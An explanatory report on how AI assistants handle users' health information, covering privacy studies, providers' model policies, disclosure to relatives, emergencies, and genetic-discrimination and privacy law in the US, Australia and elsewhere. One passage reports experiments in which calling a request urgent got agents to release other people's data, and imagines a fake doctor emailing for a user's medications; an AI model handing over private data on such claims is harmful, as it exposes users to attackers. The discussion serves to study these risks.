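Using an assistant made people less willing to accept messages that identified someone, but it did not make them reject sharing in general. When people imagined sharing their own information, acceptance of messages that clearly identified them and gave little or moderate detail fell by about 24 percentage points if an assistant sent them. Subjects and senders were about equally wary of identifying details, while recipients minded them less when the information was about someone else.

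This matters for Maya because an email to her manager on her behalf always identifies her, so her assistant has to decide what to leave out. The study is of only limited help with that decision. Two people judging the same scenario from the same position agreed on just 59% of the versions on average, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. The scenarios were also hypothetical, not specifically about health, and chosen because they broke privacy norms. An assistant can reasonably assume that a pregnancy is sensitive, but it cannot tell from a general norm what Maya is willing to share.

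Guo and colleagues warn against filling this gap with a user profile or a record of what the person has shared before. The same participant's answers varied a good deal between scenarios, so Maya's openness with a friend is poor evidence of what she would tell a client.

In a survey experiment, Tran and colleagues (2025) asked 300 US ChatGPT users to judge short descriptions of chatbot data being shared, and varied who received the data and under what safeguards. As Taheri and colleagues summarise the result, safeguards such as anonymisation mattered more than whether the recipient was trustworthy. This appears to conflict with contextual integrity, under which the recipient should matter a great deal. But the descriptions concerned organisations obtaining chat data, which a company can strip of names, so the result is weak evidence that people do not care whether a hotel or a manager learns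 about a named person's illness.

The 12 disabled adults whom Taheri and colleagues interviewed cared about who received their information, but they had different recipients in mind. Six found it easier to tell an assistant about their disability than to tell people, because the assistant needed the information and would not judge them. Three told assistants less than they would tell a person they trusted, because they were thinking of the company behind the product.

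One participant would rather tell an assistant about their low vision than tell a rideshare driver, because drivers had cancelled after learning of it. Telling the assistant did not mean this person was willing to let it tell the driver.

### What do the providers tell their models?

OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour in the Model Spec. Under the 2025 versions, models were not to answer requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if it was available online. That rule covers a stranger asking ChatGPT about Maya. OpenAI's check on sharing connected health data is more relevant to messages that ChatGPT sends on her behalf.

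The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 relies more on judgment than on fixed rules and lists individual privacy among the values Claude should weigh. Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict what it does but cannot direct it to violate users' privacy illegally. When Claude acts for one person in dealing with another, Anthropic wants it to be honest and considerate towards the other person without representing that person's interests.

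Honesty limits how far an assistant can go to protect a secret. Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to withhold information but almost never to lie. If Maya's manager asks Claude whether Maya is pregnant, Claude can decline to discuss her health, but it should not falsely say no. Declining only this question could give the answer away, so Claude would have to decline all questions about her health in the same way.

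### Facts about relatives

Maya can agree to disclose her own pregnancy, but it is less obvious that she can agree on her mother's behalf to disclose her mother's cancer. Guo and colleagues argue that a user should not have sole authority over information about someone else, especially when the stakes are high.

Taken too far, this would make assistants useless for ordinary family life. People discuss their relatives' illnesses all the time, and Maya should be able to get help with a letter to her aunt about her mother's treatment. The assistant has much less reason to add such a fact unasked. If Maya needs a week off to look after her sister, it can write that a close relative is ill. Naming the sister's diagnosis would expose someone who isn't part of the conversation and may never learn it was shared.

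Genetic results are a harder case because the same fact concerns several people. If Maya inherited her BRCA1 variant from one of her parents, each full brother or sister has a 50% chance of having it too. They might want to know, since extra screening or preventive surgery can reduce the danger from cancer.

Courts have disagreed about what doctors owe relatives in this situation. In *Pate v. Threlkel* (1995), Florida's Supreme Court held that a doctor can meet the duty by warning the patient. In *Safer v. Estate of Pack* (1996), a New Jersey appeals court declined to accept that warning the patient would always be enough. The High Court in London ruled on the case of a man with Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited brain disorder, who had refused to let his doctors tell his pregnant daughter (*ABC v St George's Healthcare NHS Trust*, 2020). The court held that his clinicians had a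 duty to weigh her interest in knowing against his confidentiality, but she lost her claim because they had not breached that duty.

An assistant has a weaker case for contacting relatives than a doctor does, because it has not examined anyone and the result Maya pasted in might be incomplete or belong to someone else. It can still tell Maya that her result matters to her siblings, which is what the Florida court expected of doctors, and help her write to them if she wants to.

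### Facts the user does not know

Sometimes an assistant could work out a fact about the user's health before the user does. For example, a woman whose father had Huntington's disease has chosen not to be tested. She asks an assistant to improve the layout of a family newsletter, which mentions that her adult son has tested positive. He almost certainly inherited the condition through her, so the assistant could infer that she will develop it too, a connection she may not have made.

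The Council of Europe's Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine (1997) recognises a right not to know. People are entitled to know what is recorded about their health, but also to have their wish not to know respected. The convention binds the states that have ratified it and does not mention assistants. The reason for the right still applies to them, because the woman cannot unlearn the fact once she is told, and in her case there is no cure to make up for the distress.

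But if a user's messages suggested a stroke, the assistant should say so at once. Whether to speak up depends on how urgent the problem is and what the person can do about it. Many inferences fall in between. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that an agent could detect cognitive decline from data it collected for unrelated tasks. Some people would want an early warning so they could see a doctor or put their affairs in order, while others would be frightened by a guess that turned out to be wrong.

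Taheri and colleagues recommend that assistants show users any disability they have inferred, so that users can confirm, correct or discard it. This is a good way to catch mistakes, but it would tell the woman in the example what she had chosen not to find out. It would be safer to ask users, before there is anything to reveal, whether they want to hear about possible health problems. Anthropic's constitution takes a similar view of conversations about a difficult diagnosis, where the person may not want to hear the odds that a treatment will work.

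None of this gives the assistant a reason to tell anyone else. If it mentioned Huntington's disease to the woman's employer, she would have no chance to object beforehand, and she might learn about her condition from her manager.

### Danger to life

Medical confidentiality has exceptions. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect someone a patient seriously threatens. In the United Kingdom, the General Medical Council allows doctors to disclose information without consent when keeping quiet could expose others to death or serious harm. Its guidance covers patients who keep driving when medically unfit.

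An assistant could learn, as a doctor might, that a lorry driver has been having seizures and has told nobody at work. It might be the only one able to warn anyone. But a doctor knows who the patient is and has usually examined them, while the assistant could be reading notes for a novel or a question about somebody's brother. Scale also makes errors more serious. If ChatGPT raised a false alarm about one in a million of the 300 million people who ask it about health each week, it would make about 300 mistaken reports a week.

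Attackers can also exploit exceptions for emergencies. In the experiments by Shapira and colleagues, calling a request urgent was enough to obtain other people's data. If someone claiming to be a hospital doctor emails Maya's assistant for a list of her medication, the assistant should not send it on the basis of that claim alone. Maya would probably want a real hospital to have the list if she were unconscious. She could arrange this beforehand, much as phone owners can make medical details visible on a locked screen.

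OpenAI said in August 2025 that its human reviewers may refer a case to the police if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. At the time, it was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should point people to emergency services when life is at risk, but for now it is largely barred from reporting human wrongdoing to outsiders on its own initiative.

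Leaving such reports to people seems better while assistants are this easy to mislead. A reviewer can look for context that the model missed, and the company can take responsibility for the decision. But this means strangers read a private conversation, and a warning may come too late. The assistant can still tell the lorry driver straight away to stop driving and see a doctor, without waiting for a reviewer.

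### When silence harms the user

An assistant that treats every health fact as a secret will sometimes let its user down. An airline needs to know if a passenger requires oxygen, and a hotel cannot provide a fridge for medicine if nobody asks for one.

In most such cases the recipient needs to know what to do but doesn't need the diagnosis. The hotel can supply the fridge without learning what the medicine is for. Some people already limit their own disclosures this way. When Taheri and colleagues asked participants whether they had told an assistant about their disability, six of the 12 first described giving it an instruction, such as a request for text that works with a screen reader. One had told ChatGPT about using a wheelchair but had never named the underlying condition.

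This approach has limits. Some needs reveal the condition, and stating even a plain need can lead to bad treatment, as with the cancelled rides. Sometimes the recipient requires the diagnosis itself, as on an airline's medical form. One participant with invisible disabilities names the conditions because people otherwise don't understand why the request matters.

When a task seems to require a health fact, the assistant should ask the user before sending it. Human agents sometimes have to do the same, and Kolt notes that asking for clarification takes the principal's time and reduces the benefit of delegating. That is a good reason not to ask Maya about every room preference. But telling a company about her health is less common and cannot be undone, so it is worth interrupting her with one question.

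For her work trip, the assistant probably doesn't need to ask. Airlines generally have no special requirements for a passenger who is ten weeks pregnant, though many want a doctor's letter from about the 28th week. If she were booking a flight for her seventh month, the assistant should tell her about the letter and let her decide what to send. She has less choice on a life insurance application, because she may be legally obliged to answer its questions truthfully.

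## What may insurers and employers do with genetic facts, illness and pregnancy?

If Maya's assistant reveals too much about her health, the harm to her depends partly on what the recipient may lawfully do with the information. In the United States, a health insurer may not charge her more because of her BRCA1 result, but a life insurer in most states may. The rules come from several statutes that Congress passed decades apart. Few people would guess that the law treats her mother's cancer as genetic information about Maya, but not her own depression.

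### What the US law on genetic discrimination forbids

The main statute is the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA), which the U.S. Congress passed as *Public Law 110–233* (2008). Congress wanted people to be able to take genetic tests without fearing discrimination. Title I covers health insurance and Title II covers employment.

According to the Federal Register's *Regulations Under the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008* (2010), Title I of the Act applies to employers' health plans, companies that sell health insurance to groups or individuals, and sellers of Medigap policies, which top up the public Medicare scheme. They may not use genetic information to decide whom to cover or what to charge. They generally may not ask customers or their relatives to take a genetic test. They also may not collect genetic information before a person's cover begins, or at any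 time for underwriting (deciding whether to cover someone, at what price and on what terms).

Three US departments interpreted "underwriting" broadly in the Federal Register's *Interim Final Rules Prohibiting Discrimination Based on Genetic Information* (2009). An employer's plan that gives staff a discount for filling in a health questionnaire breaks the law if the questionnaire asks about illness in the family, whatever the size of the discount and whatever people answer. The plan may give the discount for a questionnaire without those questions and send a second, voluntary one that includes them, as long as there is no reward for filling it in.

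An insurer may still ask for genetic information it needs to decide a claim. If Maya's plan covers breast scans only for women at high risk, and she wanted it to pay for hers, the plan could ask for her BRCA1 result and refuse to pay without it. The plan may ask only for what the decision requires, and it may not use the result to change her premium.

Title II applies to employers with at least 15 employees. They may not consider genetic information in hiring, firing, pay or promotion, and with some exceptions they may not request, require or buy it.

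### Why the mother's cancer counts and the daughter's depression does not

The Code of Federal Regulations (2020), the official collection of US agency rules, defines genetic information under Title I. The definition includes a person's own genetic tests, those of relatives, and any disease that has appeared in a relative. It also includes asking for or receiving genetic services such as counselling, so Maya's visit to a genetic counsellor counts by itself.

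The regulation counts relatives as distant as great-great-grandparents and the children of first cousins. It treats relatives by marriage or adoption like blood relatives, with the odd result that a husband's illness is genetic information about his wife. The departments took this broad approach because a congressional report had asked for the greatest possible protection. There is also a practical reason to include family illness, since an insurer that could not see Maya's test result could otherwise ask about her mother's health and get a rough version of the same information.

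A person's own disease falls outside the definition of genetic information once it is "manifested", meaning that a suitably trained professional has diagnosed it, or reasonably could, without relying mainly on genetic information. In the regulation's example, someone who carries the variant for Huntington's disease becomes occasionally moody and disoriented at 42. A neurologist examines the person and does not find enough for a diagnosis, so the disease is not manifested and the variant remains genetic information. If later symptoms support a diagnosis, GINA no longer protects the disease itself.

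The regulation lists the BRCA1 test as a genetic test, and HIV and cholesterol tests as examples of tests that are not genetic. Maya's antidepressant points to a condition of her own, so GINA doesn't cover it. GINA doesn't cover her pregnancy either, although the result of a genetic test on the fetus would count as genetic information about her.

The same illness can therefore have a different legal status depending on whose cover an insurer is pricing. In another of the regulation's examples, an employee has polycystic kidney disease, which can run in families, and has two children on the same plan. The insurer may raise the whole group's rate because of the employee's claims. It may not add a further increase because the children might develop the disease. (The example comes from 2009, and a later law stopped insurers from pricing illness in this way for individuals and small employers.)

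An assistant that withholds test results but passes on "her mother had breast cancer" would disclose family medical history, which GINA also protects. The mistake is easy to make because the remark sounds like family news.

### When a health insurer learns a genetic fact by accident

People often tell an insurer more than it asked for. Title I has an exception for genetic information that an insurer receives incidentally while collecting other information. The exception covers only the collection, so the insurer still may not use what it learned for underwriting.

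The exception also doesn't apply if the insurer could reasonably expect its question to bring in health information and didn't explicitly tell people not to provide genetic information. Commenters had warned the departments that a harmless-looking question, such as whether someone has had laboratory tests in the past two years, could easily draw out a genetic result. Some wanted insurers to be required to warn people every time, but the departments made the exception depend on a warning only where health information was likely to arrive.

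The regulation does not mention chatbots, so applying it to one requires interpretation. Suppose a health insurer's enrolment chatbot asks Maya's assistant about her "health needs". The insurer should expect health information in reply. If the chatbot gave no warning and the assistant sends the BRCA1 result, the insurer probably cannot use the exception. If the chatbot gave a clear warning, the insurer probably can, even if the assistant ignored it, because the rule depends on what the insurer told people.

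The insurer has a better defence if its chatbot only answers questions about which clinics are in its network and Maya's assistant brings up BRCA1 unprompted. The regulation defines "collect" as request, require or purchase, and the insurer did none of these. It would face difficulty later if the software that prices renewals could read old chats, because GINA forbids insurers to discriminate on the basis of genetic information even when they obtained it lawfully, for instance before the Act took effect.

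### When an employer learns one by accident

Title II uses a broad definition of "request." The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acquisition of genetic information* includes searching the internet for information about a person in a way that is likely to turn up genetic information, actively listening to other people's conversations to obtain it, and asking about someone's current health in a way that is likely to reveal it.

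The law makes an exception for genetic information that an employer acquires inadvertently. A supervisor who overhears a conversation about an employee's mother, or asks "How are you?" and hears about the mother's diagnosis, has not broken the law. An unsolicited email from a colleague about an employee's relative also counts as inadvertent. *Genetic Nondiscrimination Law Affects Many Work Practices*, from the accounting firm Porte Brown, calls this the "water cooler" exception and notes that it can cease to apply if the supervisor asks follow-up questions. The regulation's examples of probing questions are whether other relatives have the condition and whether the employee has been tested.

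The exception is narrower when the employer has asked for medical information, such as to support an employee's request for a different chair or shorter hours. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), genetic information in the reply does not generally count as inadvertent unless the employer told the employee or doctor not to provide it. An employer that uses the regulation's model wording for this warning gets the exception automatically. An employer that gave no warning can still argue that it asked a narrow question and got too broad an answer.

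An employer that has genetic information must keep it confidential. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Confidentiality* (2018) requires employers to keep written genetic information, including electronic records, in medical files separate from personnel files. Employers need not write down genetic information they receive orally, but they must still keep it confidential. They may disclose genetic information only in a few cases, such as at the employee's written request or under a court order that specifically authorises it.

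If Maya's assistant emails her manager that she needs Friday off because of her mother's breast cancer, the manager has probably received genetic information inadvertently. The company has done nothing wrong by receiving it. But the email is now in the manager's inbox, not in a separate medical file, and forwarding it to the team to explain her absence could breach the duty of confidentiality. This too is an interpretation, because the regulation doesn't discuss messages from an employee's own software.

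An employer's own chatbot raises harder questions. A supervisor can hear about an employee's sick parent and write nothing down, but a chatbot usually keeps a written record of everything. Language models also often reply with a sympathetic question, so a chatbot told about a mother's cancer may ask whether the illness runs in the family. If a supervisor asked that, the exception would no longer apply. An employer could hardly expect a better result when the question comes from software it chose and set up.

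Two other workplace tools look risky on the same reading. A recruitment assistant that searches the web for everything about a candidate may be making a "request" if the search is likely to find information about illness in the candidate's family. A tool that records and summarises every meeting does not seem much like a supervisor who happens to overhear something. But the regulation refers to listening for the purpose of obtaining genetic information, so an employer could reply that it used the tool only to produce minutes.

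In all these cases, GINA places duties on the employer or insurer. It does not forbid Maya's assistant from giving them the information, and it helps her only if she can find out that they used it.

### The gap, and how Australia closed it for life insurance

GINA does not cover life insurance, disability insurance (which replaces income when someone cannot work) or long-term care insurance, the markets where a serious inherited risk affects the price most. Unless state law prevents it, insurers in these markets may ask about Maya's BRCA1 result and charge her more because of it.

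Australia has gone further in life insurance. The Australian Parliament's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Genetic Testing Protections in Life Insurance and Other Measures)* (2026) added section 33H to the country's insurance contracts law, effective 8 October 2026. It replaced a 2019 industry promise that let insurers ask for genetic test results on larger policies, such as those with more than A$500,000 of death cover.

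Only an insurer can commit the offence. In deciding whether to offer cover, or on what terms, it must not take into account an assessment of the person's risk if the insurer, or anyone who helped with the assessment, solicited or used protected genetic information for it. The offence is one of strict liability, so the prosecution need not prove intent. It applies whether or not the information changed the result.

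A separate civil penalty can reach A$1.65 million, according to *Genetic testing ban for life insurers now in force* (Cueto, 2026). The financial regulator ASIC enforces the ban. Customers can also complain to the country's financial complaints authority, according to *Brokers take note as AFCA gains power to hear genetic testing complaints* (Libatique, 2026).

To "solicit" genetic information includes asking for a kind of information that contains it. Regulation Tomorrow (2026), a law firm's blog, explains that this should stop insurers from requesting a person's complete medical records when a test result might be in them. An insurer that receives a result by accident does not break the law merely by handling or deleting it. Unlike the American exceptions, this exception does not depend on a warning. However, a chatbot that invited people to upload their complete medical records would probably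 fall under the broad meaning of "solicit".

An insurer may use a genetic result in a person's favour. Someone whose father had Huntington's disease, and who has tested negative, would want the insurer to know. The conditions are strict:

- The person, their authorised doctor or their agent gave the information knowingly.
- The insurer did not solicit it.
- The insurer obtained written consent, on ASIC's form if there is one.
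- Using the information did not disadvantage the person or anyone else the policy covers.

Under the last condition, if Maya's assistant volunteered her BRCA1 result, an Australian insurer could not lawfully raise her price because of it, even if she had signed the form. It is an open question whether an AI assistant could count as her "agent" under the Act. *Key issues*, an Australian Senate committee report, records evidence from the Australian Human Rights Commission, which objected to insurance brokers giving consent for their clients because brokers have financial incentives.

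### Family history in Australia

Under the Australian Act, protected genetic information covers genetic tests on Maya and her blood relatives, including whether any of them has had a test or a doctor has recommended one. It does not cover the name of a disease that a doctor has diagnosed in her or a blood relative. An Australian life insurer may therefore ask whether Maya's mother had breast cancer, and charge Maya more if she did, but it may not ask whether her mother had a BRCA1 test. A US health insurer may not use either fact to set Maya's premium.

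This was a deliberate choice. The insurers' trade body told the Senate committee that it welcomed insurers' continued use of family history, and the Australian Treasury's *Legislation passed to ban the use of adverse genetic testing results* (2026) lists signs, symptoms and diagnosed diseases among the things insurers may still use. As a result, people with a sick parent must pay for a risk they may not have inherited, and the law protects a carrier with a healthy family more fully than one whose relatives have fallen ill.

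A more awkward gap is that the Act may not stop insurers from inferring a genetic result from a person's medical care. If a woman of 30 has a breast scan every year, a doctor has probably identified her as high-risk. The Human Rights Commission and Jane Tiller, a public health researcher at Monash University, asked Parliament to ban insurers from making these inferences, but the definition in the final Act has no such clause. The Act's wide definition of genetic testing includes interpreting some biological markers to infer a variant, so it might still cover an insurer that deliberately used scans to detect one, but a list of appointments doesn't easily fit that wording.

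The names of conditions can also mislead. ASGC's *Development of Regulations for the ban on use of genetic testing* (2026), from a professional body for genetic counsellors, says that "Lynch syndrome" sounds like a diagnosis, although it includes people who only have a higher risk of certain cancers. The Australian Treasury's *Insurance Contracts Amendment (Genetic Testing Protections in Life Insurance) Regulations 2026* (2026), a draft released for comment in June, addresses this by listing Lynch syndrome, Huntington's disease and other conditions for which information about genetic testing counts as protected.

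The ban applies to a new decision even if the insurer obtained the result years ago, but it does not affect an existing policy until the customer and insurer agree to change it. Tiller objected that people who had honestly declared a result would have to keep paying extra for it or apply again at an older age.

### Canada, the United Kingdom, Florida and Illinois

Canada's Genetic Non-Discrimination Act of 2017 began as a private member's bill. The Library of Parliament's *Legislative Summary of Bill S-201* describes the worry behind the bill, which was that people who disclosed a genetic risk might be refused insurance or a job. The Act makes it a crime to demand a genetic test or its result as a condition of a contract or service. A business may use a result only with the person's written consent. These rules apply to both life insurers and employers, but they don't stop insurers from asking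 about family illness. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of C$1 million. The Supreme Court upheld the Act in 2020 by five votes to four.

In the United Kingdom, the government and the insurers' association have agreed on a Code on Genetic Testing and Insurance (2018). Insurers that follow it do not require anyone to take a predictive test, which estimates the risk of a future illness. They may ask for the result of such a test only if it is for Huntington's disease and the person is applying for more than £500,000 of life cover. They may still consider family history and diagnostic tests on people who are already ill. Progress Educational Trust's *Australia bans life insurance providers from using genetic data to restrict coverage* (2026) describes the UK as still relying largely on this voluntary code.

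A 2020 Florida law bars life, disability and long-term care insurers from refusing cover or setting prices on the basis of a genetic test unless the person has a diagnosis. Insurers there may still ask about family illness and use a diagnosis in the medical record, even one that rests on a genetic test. *Genetic Testing Legislation Across States* (Rickard, 2022) found that Florida was the only state with significant limits on life insurers' use of genetic test results. Other states may follow, and could copy the draft *Model Act Regarding Life Insurers’ Use of Genetic Information* (2025) from NCOIL, an organisation of state legislators. Like Florida's law, the draft defines genetic information by reference to testing.

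Illinois's Genetic Information Privacy Act lets individuals sue for at least $2,500 for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional or reckless one, without having to prove a financial loss. Since 2023, workers have brought many cases against employers whose pre-employment medical examinations asked about family illness. A bill introduced in 2019 to amend the Act would have stopped life insurers from using genetic information in underwriting, but legislators removed that part and instead restricted the companies that sell genetic tests directly to the public (DePonte, 2022, *S.247 Report*). How far the Act binds life insurers is less clear in Illinois than how far Florida's law binds them.

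The table shows what a life insurer may use against an applicant.

| Place | Predictive genetic test | Illness in the family | Applicant's own diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most US states | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Florida | No | Yes | Yes |
| Australia | No | Yes | Yes |
| Canada | Only with written consent | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Only Huntington's disease, above £500,000 | Yes | Yes |

An assistant that learned from GINA that family history is off limits would be wrong about life insurance in every one of these places.

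### Illness and pregnancy in US health insurance

Two other laws provide most of the protection for Maya's depression and pregnancy in US health insurance. The first, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), is best known for medical privacy, but it also bars employers' health plans from charging one employee more than a similar colleague because of a "health factor". The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) lists physical and mental illness, medical history, past claims and disability among these factors. HIPAA also stopped these plans from treating pregnancy as a pre-existing condition.

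People who bought their own insurance had much weaker protection until 2014, when the main rules of the Affordable Care Act (ACA) took effect. Before then, insurers in that market often refused pregnant applicants. Under the ACA, insurers that sell to individuals and small employers must accept everyone and cover maternity care. They may vary the price only by age, location, family size and tobacco use.

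Illness can still affect the price of health cover. Insurers may charge a large employer more if its staff have had expensive claims, but the employer cannot pass the increase on specifically to the people who were ill. Employers may also reward staff for meeting health targets, such as a certain blood pressure. The reward can be up to 30% of the cost of an employee's cover, or 50% if the programme aims to reduce smoking. The plan must offer people who cannot reasonably meet the target another way to earn the reward. Short-term health policies fall outside the ACA's main rules, and their sellers can refuse someone who is ill or pregnant unless state law forbids it.

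### Illness and pregnancy at work

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) protects people whose condition substantially limits a major life activity, as depression often does. An employer with at least 15 employees may not dismiss Maya for her depression if she can do the job with reasonable adjustments. It may not ask about her health before offering her a job. Once she works there, its medical questions must relate to the job and serve a business need.

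The ADA protects employees less than GINA does when they reveal more about their health than their employer asked. It requires employers to keep confidential what they learn through a medical examination or inquiry. In *EEOC v. Thrivent Financial* (2012), a temporary programmer missed work, and his supervisor emailed to ask what was going on. The programmer replied that he had severe migraines, which the company later mentioned to someone checking his references. A federal appeals court held that the ADA did not require the company to keep the migraines confidential, because the supervisor had asked about an absence, not about the programmer's health.

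If Maya's assistant answers a similar email by mentioning her depression, that reasoning suggests the ADA's confidentiality rule would not apply. If the assistant mentioned her mother's cancer instead, GINA's rule probably would apply. Most people would expect the law to protect an employee's own diagnosis at least as much as her mother's.

The Pregnancy Discrimination Act of 1978 forbids employers with at least 15 employees to treat a woman worse because she is pregnant. The Pregnant Workers Fairness Act, in force since 2023, adds a right to reasonable adjustments, such as extra breaks or lighter work. Neither law forbids a manager to know about a pregnancy. An early leak still takes away Maya's choice of when to tell, and if she then misses a promotion, she will have to show that her pregnancy was the reason.

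Outside health insurance, insurers may generally consider both illness and pregnancy when setting prices. The ADA lets insurers classify risks in line with state law, and a life insurer will usually want to know about treatment for depression. Life insurers often accept a healthy pregnant applicant on normal terms, but may postpone the decision if there are complications. Individual disability policies often don't cover a pregnancy that began before the policy did.

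The next table applies the US rules to the four facts in the assistant's memory. Each cell shows whether the recipient may count the fact against Maya.

| Fact | Health insurer under the ACA | Employer with 15 or more staff | Life insurer in most states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her mother's breast cancer | No (GINA) | No (GINA) | Yes |
| Her BRCA1 result | No (GINA) | No (GINA) | Yes |
| Her treatment for depression | No (ACA) | No, if the depression is a disability and she can do the job (ADA) | Yes |
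| Her pregnancy | No (ACA) | No (Pregnancy Discrimination Act) | Yes, within state law |

### The insurers' argument: adverse selection

Insurers object to bans on their use of genetic information because of adverse selection, which happens when people who know they are at high risk buy more cover than others at a price that doesn't reflect the risk. Advisor.ca's *Does this genetic testing bill threaten the insurance industry?* quotes Stephen Frank of the Canadian Life and Health Insurance Association as saying that "equal information is absolutely at the core of insurance". On this argument, someone who learns she is likely to die young could buy millions of dollars of cover at the ordinary price.

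The size of the problem depends on how many people know of a high risk, how high it is, and how much extra cover they buy. Let $p$ be the share of customers who carry a harmful variant, and let carriers buy $k$ times as much cover as other customers. If $c_L$ is the expected cost of claims per dollar of cover for ordinary customers and $c_H$ is the cost for carriers, the average cost is

$$\bar{c} = \frac{(1-p)\,c_L + p\,k\,c_H}{(1-p) + p\,k}$$

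Suppose 1% of customers are carriers and their expected claims are three times as high as other customers'. If carriers buy the same amount of cover as everyone else, the average cost per unit of cover is 2% higher than it would be without them. If they buy five times as much, it is nearly 10% higher. Insurers fear that the higher price will then drive away healthy customers and raise the average cost again.

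The formula helps explain why actuaries often prefer a ban on using genetic test results that applies only up to a set amount of cover, rather than a total ban. Australia's Actuaries Institute recommended such a limit because tests are becoming more predictive. Below the limit, people with a genetic risk could buy ordinary cover without disclosing a test result, and above it the insurer could ask for the result. The Australian Act has no such limit, and a financial advisers' association told the Senate committee that existing customers might pay for other people's very large policies.

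Whether people buy more insurance after learning they have a genetic risk seems to depend on the kind of insurance. Cathleen Zick and colleagues reported in 2000 that women who had tested positive for a BRCA1 variant did not buy more life insurance than women who had not taken the test. But in 2005 they reported that, among adults who learned their genetic risk of Alzheimer's disease, about 17% of those with the higher-risk gene changed their long-term care insurance within a year, against 2% of those without it. Emily Oster and colleagues (2010) found that carriers of the Huntington's variant were up to five times as likely as the general population to own long-term care insurance.

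These results make sense together. Alzheimer's and Huntington's disease can both require years of expensive care, which a long-term care policy pays for. A woman with a BRCA1 variant can reduce her risk through screening or surgery, and may have no particular reason to want a larger payment on her death. There is therefore good evidence of adverse selection in long-term care insurance, but only weak evidence of it in the life insurance Maya wants. However, the studies were small, and the BRCA1 study took place when insurers could ask about test results, which may have discouraged carriers from applying.

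Forecasts of how a ban on insurers' use of genetic test results would affect life insurance differ widely. In a 2014 paper for the Canadian Institute of Actuaries, Robert Howard estimated that a ban would eventually raise death rates among insured people aged 20 to 60 by 36% for men and 58% for women. He assumed that many people who tested positive would buy large policies, but the BRCA1 study did not find this behaviour. AGenDA's *Submission on the Contracts of Insurance Bill*, from campaigners for a ban in New Zealand, cites studies and models from Canada and Australia in which the effect on insurers was negligible. Both sides have an interest in the answer. Canada's life insurance market has survived since the country's 2017 ban, which counts against the direst warnings, but few people have yet had tests that predict an early death with any confidence.

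A ban also has benefits that don't appear in an insurer's accounts. *Use of genetic testing information by life insurers* (Office of Impact Analysis, 2024), an Australian government assessment, reports that many people delay or refuse useful genetic tests because they fear the effect on their insurance. In one Australian study that witnesses cited to the Senate committee, the share of people declining a test for bowel cancer risk more than doubled once researchers told them about the possible effect on insurance. The fear has some basis, since industry research from 2021 found that about 10% of people who disclosed a genetic result were refused cover or offered worse terms.

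Even under a ban on using genetic test results, insurers keep much of their information because they may still ask about family illness and existing disease. This limits adverse selection, since most people who seek a BRCA1 or Huntington's test do so after a relative has fallen ill. Cheap testing of people with no family history would weaken that safeguard. Australia's Act requires a review every five years, so the first official review of a total ban with no limit on cover is due after October 2031.

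## Which privacy laws bind the company that runs the assistant?

Laws on genetic discrimination restrict the insurers and employers who might receive Maya's health facts, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which hold those facts first. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, usually doesn't restrict these companies either, though many Americans assume it does. A US provider is subject mainly to consumer protection law, which largely requires it to keep its own promises, and to a few state statutes. The European Union's general data protection law also applies to assistants, and the EU's highest court has extended it to data that only suggest a sensitive fact.

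### HIPAA follows the holder, not the data

HIPAA's privacy rules bind health care providers, health plans, the clearinghouses that process medical bills, and the contractors who handle patient data for them. *A New Bill Would Extend Health Privacy Law to Your Phone*, from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, gives the example of a list of prescriptions. HIPAA requires a pharmacy to protect the list, but it doesn't apply to a discount app that holds the same list.

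Maya's clinic therefore has to keep her BRCA1 result confidential. She has a right to a copy, but Johnson (2026), in *Bill Seeking HIPAA-like Protections for Consumer Health Data Advanced by Senate Committee*, explains that HIPAA no longer covers that copy once the clinic has sent it to her. This applies whether she pastes the result into a chat or has ChatGPT fetch it from the hospital, and the clinic's own copy stays protected either way. Christakis found that none of the five consumer health products he compared operates as a HIPAA-covered entity.

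It makes some sense that the law doesn't follow the record. Patients need to be free to show their records to anyone they like, and a law that followed the record would put Maya's sister under a legal duty as soon as Maya showed her the letter. But this reasoning applies less well to a company that holds the records of millions of people.

HIPAA applies when a hospital or health insurer supplies the assistant. The AI company then becomes a contractor, or "business associate", and must sign a contract that limits what it does with patient data. OpenAI sells a separate product for this, ChatGPT for Healthcare, which the law firm Epstein Becker Green says has HIPAA-compliant options. If Maya asked the same model about the same test result, first through her hospital's website and then through a consumer app on her phone, HIPAA would protect only the first conversation.

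| Who holds Maya's BRCA1 result | Does HIPAA bind the holder? |
|---|---|
| Her clinic | Yes |
| An AI company running the clinic's own assistant | Yes, as a contractor |
| Her health insurer, including its chatbot | Yes |
| The provider of her personal assistant | No |
| A life insurer | No |
| Her manager | No |

### Promises, and the agency that enforces them

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that treat consumers unfairly or deceive them. A company that promises to keep health data private and then shares it has deceived its users, whether or not HIPAA applies. In 2023 the FTC brought such a case against GoodRx, a drug discount company, for passing users' prescriptions and health conditions to Facebook and Google. GoodRx paid $1.5 million and agreed to stop sharing health data for advertising.

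An earlier case concerned Flo, an app for tracking periods and pregnancies, which had promised to keep its users' health data private. According to the FTC, Flo sent Facebook, Google and others records of what users did in the app, under labels that showed when someone was pregnant. Flo settled in 2021 without paying a fine, and agreed to get users' consent before sharing their health data. In private lawsuits, Google later agreed to pay $48 million and Flo $8 million, and a California jury found in August 2025 that Meta, Facebook's owner, had broken the state's wiretapping law.

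Enforcement of this kind works best against a company that has made a clear promise. OpenAI promises less about health conversations in its November 2026 documents than it did in its July launch post, so the FTC has less to enforce. The FTC can also call a practice unfair without a promise, but it must then show substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid. One email telling Maya's manager about her pregnancy would be unlikely to lead to a federal case. A provider that knew its assistant regularly sent such emails would be more likely to face one.

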